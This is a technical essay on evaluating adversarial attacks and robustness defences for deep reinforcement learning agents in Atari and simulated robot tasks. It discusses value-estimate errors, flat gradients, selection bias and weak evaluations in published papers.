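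A DQN agent chooses from a short list of actions, so an attacker only needs value estimates that rank those actions correctly. Attacking a robot with continuous actions also requires knowing how Q changes as the action changes, which is why Robust Sarsa penalises sharp changes in Q.

### Checking an estimate in the simulator

Anyone with a simulator that can return to a saved state can measure these errors directly.

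1. Run the agent and save the simulator's full state s at randomly chosen steps.
2. At each saved state, run the attack, note the action a that it triggers, and record the critic's Q(s,a).
3. Return the simulator to s, apply a, and let the agent continue on true observations. Add up the discounted rewards.
4. Repeat step 3 with different random numbers, and average.
5. Do the same for the agent's normal action and for a few other actions.

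The rollout averages estimate the clean action values. Checking an estimate of value under attack requires leaving the attacker on after the first action. At a discount factor of 0.99, a rollout can stop after about 460 steps, since later rewards add at most 1% of the largest possible return.

The number of rollouts needed depends on how random the task is. If single returns have a standard deviation of 50, measuring the difference between two actions to within a standard error of 5 takes 200 rollouts of each. In simulated robot tasks, the physics usually gives the same result every time, so one rollout per action is enough if the agent's own sampling is switched off.

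The evaluator can use the rollouts to measure each kind of error separately. The average difference between the estimates and the returns measures the error in level. The share of action pairs that the critic ranks correctly measures the quality of its ranking. To test the slope, the evaluator can shift the action slightly in the direction that the critic predicts will lower the return, and check whether the return falls.

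They also help explain a failed attack. If the triggered action reduced the agent's return by much less than the critic predicted, the value estimate is wrong. If the estimate is accurate, the evaluator can draw a few hundred random observations from B(s) and check whether any triggers an action with a lower estimated value than the search found. If one does, the search failed to find the worst action. Even if both pass, the attack may still miss traps like state M, because it minimises the clean value. The agent's robustness is a good explanation only once a learned adversary or PA-AD has also failed.

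Such tests seem to be rare in papers on attacks, although nobody appears to have counted them. These papers normally report the total reward under attack. Liang and colleagues compared their estimate with measured reward, but only as two trends over training. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes the one-state test for DQN agents and then reports a variant that forces mistakes in many states of the same episode.

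### Robust training can scramble the ranking

The variant comes from an earlier paper, Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*. It works as follows. Rank the actions in every state by their Q-values. Pick a share of the states at random, and make the agent take its second-ranked action there and its top-ranked action everywhere else. Then compute the drop in performance:

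P = (clean score − score with forced actions) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

A drop of 0 means that the forced actions cost nothing, and a drop of 1 means that the agent reached the minimum score.

The 2021 experiments averaged results over 10 episodes and compared an ordinary double DQN agent with SA-DDQN, the DQN counterpart of SA-PPO. SA-DDQN training penalises the network if a permitted perturbation could change the top-ranked action. Taking the second-ranked action reduced performance more for the SA-DDQN agents than for the ordinary ones. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's performance drop never exceeded 0.55, even when Korkmaz forced the second-ranked action in a large share of states.

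The 2026 paper also forces the lowest-ranked action, and it adds agents from two other defences, including the one by Oikarinen and colleagues. The figures below average the drop over all shares of states from 0 to 1:

| Game | Agent | Second-ranked action | Lowest-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | ordinary | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| BankHeist | robustly trained | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | ordinary | 0.247 | 0.393 |
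| RoadRunner | robustly trained | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | ordinary | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | robustly trained | 0.351 | 0.241 |

For the ordinary agents, the lowest-ranked action does the most harm, as it should, although the difference in Freeway is within the margin of error. For the robustly trained agents, the order is reversed in all three games, so an attacker who aims for the action with the lowest Q-value will on average trigger a milder mistake than one who aims for the action with the second-highest. The greedy worst-case test, which Oikarinen and colleagues designed to evaluate robustly trained agents, has the same problem because it also picks the listed action with the lowest score.

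Korkmaz goes further and concludes that robust training makes these values essentially random, but the experiment is weaker evidence for that claim. Q(s,a) is the value of taking one wrong action and then playing normally, while the experiment may force wrong actions dozens of times in an episode. An action that does almost no harm once could still be ruinous when repeated. Repetition is a less likely explanation for the reversal because the reversal appears at every share of states, including small shares where mistakes are isolated, but the one-state test would settle the question.

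The difference between the two kinds of agent is also weak evidence of how accurate their value estimates are. The second-ranked action might reduce the robust agent's performance more than the ordinary agent's simply because it is a worse action for the robust agent. The only way to test an agent's ranking is to check whether the actions it ranks lower reduce its own performance more.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the reversal. Korkmaz constructs a problem with two states and three actions in which one action is best in the first state, another is best in the second, and the third is second-best in both. Suppose, for illustration, that the best, second-best and worst actions in each state are worth 1, 0.30 and 0.25. The penalty lowers the score of the action that is always second-best, because it is the closest to the best action in both states. It raises the scores of the other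 two, because each must have the highest score in one state. The value function is linear, so raising an action's score in the state where it is best also raises it in the state where it is worst.

If the first and third scores rise by 15% and the second falls by 15%, the three values become 1.15, 0.255 and 0.2875. The agent acts as before, and a perturbation is less likely to change its choice. But the action really worth 0.30 now has the lowest score, so an attacker looking for the worst action would choose it over the one worth 0.25. The paper proves that a change of this kind can lower the training loss.

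The same example shows overestimation, since the best action is worth 1 but is estimated at 1.15. Korkmaz found that robustly trained agents had higher top Q-values than ordinary agents with similar scores. If the rewards have the same scale, the two sets of values can't both be accurate, but only a comparison with actual returns would show how wrong each is.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas and colleagues found that PPO's value network fitted its training targets better than it fitted the true values. This is the best-known comparison of PPO's value estimates with actual returns, but it is several years old. PPO can still learn well because it uses the network mainly to reduce noise in its updates, whereas an attacker relies on the estimate much more heavily. No similar measurement seems to exist for agents whose observations are under attack.

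### States that only occur under attack

A critic might pass the rollout test on normal episodes and still fail during an attack, because recordings of normal behaviour lack the states that the attack leads to. How much this matters depends on the task. In Hopper, the episode ends when the robot falls, so the attacker needs good guidance only until then. A HalfCheetah episode always runs for its full length, so the attacker has to keep making good choices with the robot in unfamiliar positions. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, one HalfCheetah agent earned an average reward of 2,170 with a standard deviation of 2,097, so the attack must have stopped the robot in some episodes and barely slowed it in others. A value function that works only in some states would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes.

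*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the shift in a related setting, where an adversary applies physical forces to a simulated walker during training. The paper plots the walker's torso height, uprightness and speed at 50,000 sampled training steps. Under an unrestrained adversary, many of the states were close to failure, with a low, tilted torso and almost no forward speed.

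Wu and colleagues use agents with two critics that learn the same values from different starting weights. They report that the critics' estimates for the same action can differ greatly under attack. Training uses the lower estimate, which normally prevents overestimation but makes the values too low when the estimates differ greatly.

If two critics give 80 and 20 for the same action, an attacker can tell without any rollouts that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, since both critics may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Wu and colleagues add a penalty on the squared difference between the critics. This may well steady the training, but it also makes disagreement less useful as a warning, because the penalty can bring the two estimates together without bringing either closer to the truth.

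A better remedy is to collect the missing data by attacking the agent for a random number of steps, stopping, and recording what the agent does afterwards. Sarsa trained on these recordings learns clean values in the states that the attack reaches. The rollout test should also start from states saved during attacked episodes.

### Flat gradients

Even with perfect values, the search needs a gradient that leads from the observation to a worse action. Suppose one unit in the policy network computes

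h = tanh(200x − 10)

where x is the change in one sensor reading and the attacker may choose any x from −0.075 to 0.075. With no change, h is −1. At x = 0.075 it is almost +1, which might reverse the robot's action. But tanh is so flat at −10 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the attacker's first step goes nowhere. Small movements reveal nothing, and the harmful observation lies well within the limit.

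Starting from random points would solve this case, because h is positive above 0.05 and a sixth of the permitted range lies there. But if a hundred such readings all had to change together, random starts would almost never succeed.

Flat gradients can also come from a robot's action limits. If the policy outputs a torque of 3 and the motor delivers at most 1, small changes in the output have no effect, although a large enough decrease would.

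The easiest way to check for a failed search is to compare the attack with random noise. The limit also permits noise, so something is wrong with a gradient attack that does less damage. In the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the critic attack left a higher reward than noise on 14 of the 28 agents, compared with 3 for MAD and 1 for Robust Sarsa. Because these agents use PPO, the critic attack minimises V(ŝ), which is the wrong objective. Its poor results may come from this rather than from flat gradients.

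Inkawhich and colleagues' Snooping attack offers a fairer comparison because it can use the same objective as MAD without using the agent's gradients. Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 episodes, trained a network of the same design to imitate the agent, ran MAD on the imitation, and gave the agent the resulting observations. Snooping produced a lower reward than MAD did when run directly on the agent for 19 of the 28 agents, even though an attack on a copy should normally be weaker than an attack on the original.

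Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but three exceed two standard errors. The largest is on a HalfCheetah agent with memory, whose reward fell to 4,088 under Snooping and to 4,768 under MAD. MAD beat Snooping by more than two standard errors in five other comparisons. Flat gradients in the agent's network would explain Snooping's three wins, but MAD may instead have found larger changes of action that happened to reduce reward less. Comparing how far each attack moved the action distribution would show which explanation is right.

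### Agents trained against a weak attack

The errors matter most when someone uses a failed attack to argue that an agent is robust. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents against the critic attack, following Pattanaik and colleagues, and then tested them with other attacks:

| Robot | No attack | Critic attack | Random noise | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,755 | 2,681 | 2,265 | 1,395 | 1,219 | 291 |
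| Walker2d | 4,058 | 4,058 | 2,840 | 2,927 | 1,713 | 733 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,241 | 5,440 | 2,910 | 1,773 | 1,602 | 447 |
| Ant | 3,469 | 3,469 | 2,346 | 1,427 | 1,289 | −672 |

The Hopper agent keeps 97% of its reward under the attack it trained against, 44% under Robust Sarsa and 11% under the learned adversary. An evaluator with only the critic attack would have called all four agents robust. Random noise did more damage than the critic attack to all four, which was enough to refute that conclusion.

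Agents trained against the critic attack were not much more robust than ordinary ones, either. Under the learned adversary, the ordinary Hopper agent earned a reward of 636, more than twice that of the agent trained against the critic attack. The ordinary agent also did better on Walker2d, but training against the critic attack helped on HalfCheetah and Ant.

On Walker2d and Ant, the reward under the critic attack matches the clean reward exactly, including the standard deviation. This could happen if the attack's gradient was zero everywhere, leaving every observation unchanged, and both tests used the same random numbers. The table may instead repeat a figure by mistake.

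Training against a critic attack can make that attack fail in two ways. The agent may learn to handle the particular observations the attack produces. Or training may change the critic so that its gradient no longer leads to harmful observations, even though those observations would still be as harmful as before. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations. An evaluator could distinguish between them by attacking the agent with the critic of another agent trained without the attack.

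An attack that lowers one agent's reward may raise another's. The critic attack cut the ordinary Hopper agent's reward from 3,167 to 1,464, so the code evidently works. On a Hopper agent that had trained against a learned adversary, the same attack raised the reward from 2,559 to 3,497, a gain of about six standard errors. Testing an attack on an undefended agent is a useful way to check the code, but it doesn't show that the attack will expose the weaknesses of a defended agent.

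### When thirty value functions do no better than noise

MAD also beat Robust Sarsa most clearly on the same Hopper agent, by about four standard errors. The agent's reward was 2,153 under random noise and 2,329 under Robust Sarsa with the best of its 30 value functions, so Robust Sarsa did no better than an attack with no information about the agent. On the Walker2d agent with the same training, the two attacks were again about equal, with rewards of 3,367 under Robust Sarsa and 3,384 under noise.

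But the learned adversary reduced the two agents' returns to 976 and 2,213. The value functions therefore either failed to identify the harmful actions or led the search away from the observations that would have triggered them. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the estimates with actual returns, so we can't tell which from their results.

MAD is a useful second attack here because it doesn't use a critic, so a critic's errors can't affect it. The theorem that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 implies that every harmful attack has to change the agent's actions noticeably at some point. MAD maximizes that change directly, whereas an attack that relies on a wrong value function can steer the agent towards actions that are safer than its normal one.

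Robust Sarsa can also give a misleading picture of an agent's progress. Zhang and colleagues used it to test a Hopper agent at five points in training. Over the last fifth of training, the reward under attack fell from 3,181 to 2,244, while the clean reward fell only from 3,569 to 3,291. The agent may have become less robust, or the value function for the finished agent may have been better, which would make the attack stronger. Training the value function again at both points would help to distinguish these explanations.

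### The lowest of many averages

Choosing the strongest of many attacks creates an error in the opposite direction. For the ordinary Hopper agent without attack, a 50-episode average has a standard error of about 77 points. If scores vary as much under attack and an evaluator tries 30 equally strong attacks, their averages will still differ by chance, and the lowest will on average be about 157 points below the true reward.

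The size of this bias grows slowly with the number of attempts. For averages that follow a normal distribution, it is:

| Equally strong attacks | Bias in standard errors | Bias at a standard error of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 90 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 157 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 193 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 211 |

These figures are close to the worst case. If one attack is far stronger than the rest, it will have the lowest average regardless of sampling noise, and the bias nearly disappears.

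A large spread between episodes makes the problem worse. Robust Sarsa reduced the reward of the HalfCheetah agent mentioned earlier to 2,170, with a standard error of 297, so the bias could be as large as 605. The learned adversary reduced the same agent's reward to 2,709, with a standard error of only 11. Picking the lowest of 30 noisy averages could therefore account for Robust Sarsa's entire 539-point lead.

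Researchers can remove the bias by rerunning the attack with the lowest average on new episodes and reporting only the new result, since those episodes had no influence on the choice. This takes 50 more episodes on top of the 1,500 used in the search. Zhang and colleagues don't mention such a rerun.

Selection bias makes an agent look slightly worse than it is, so it is a much smaller problem for a claim of robustness than a weak attack is. For example, the critic attack made the Hopper agent trained against it look 2,390 points better than the learned adversary did. Selection bias matters more when comparing attacks, particularly if one had 200 attempts and the other had one.

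### Attacks in recent robustness papers

Recent papers vary widely in how hard they test their defences. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence for a simulated driving agent against only one attack, the fast gradient sign method. The agent is an ordinary DQN that observes 25 numbers and chooses among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. The defence applies three filters to each observation and gives the agent the average of the results. One filter adds random noise, another passes the observation through an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce normal observations), and the third keeps only the main patterns in the data.

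On a motorway, the attack reduced the average reward from 30.6 to 5.9, and the defence raised it to 18.4. In a merging task, the attack reduced the reward from 11.9 to 2.9, and the defence raised it to 11.5 and cut the collision rate from 0.69 to 0.02.

The recovery looks almost complete, but the attacker computed the gradient on the undefended policy and so designed the perturbation for an observation that the agent never received. An attacker who knew about the filters could backpropagate through the autoencoder and the pattern filter, average the gradient over several draws of the noise, and take more than one step. The attacker could also use the agent's Q network to target a harmful action, such as speeding up behind another car. Mohan and colleagues tested none of this, so their results show only that the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

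Surviving strong attacks within the perturbation limit doesn't show how an agent will handle changes outside it. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested Atari agents on image changes that require neither gradients nor values, such as rotation and brightening. Over a range of brightness changes, the scores of robustly trained agents collapsed, while ordinary agents were almost unaffected. Blurring had the opposite effect in BankHeist, removing 98% of the ordinary agent's possible score but less than 1% of the SA-DDQN agent's. These changes usually far exceed the limit, so they don't show that gradient attacks missed anything within it.

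Wu and colleagues use a more demanding test, in which they freeze the trained agent and train a new adversary against it. The agent can't have adapted to this adversary, and the test doesn't depend on the agent's own critic. On their walking task, their agents averaged a score of 300 under the new adversary, compared with 254 for the next most recent method. With five training runs each, this lead is only about one and a half standard errors. They didn't train an adversary against the ordinary agent, whose score in the same table comes from runs without one, so the results don't show how much damage such an adversary could do to an undefended agent.
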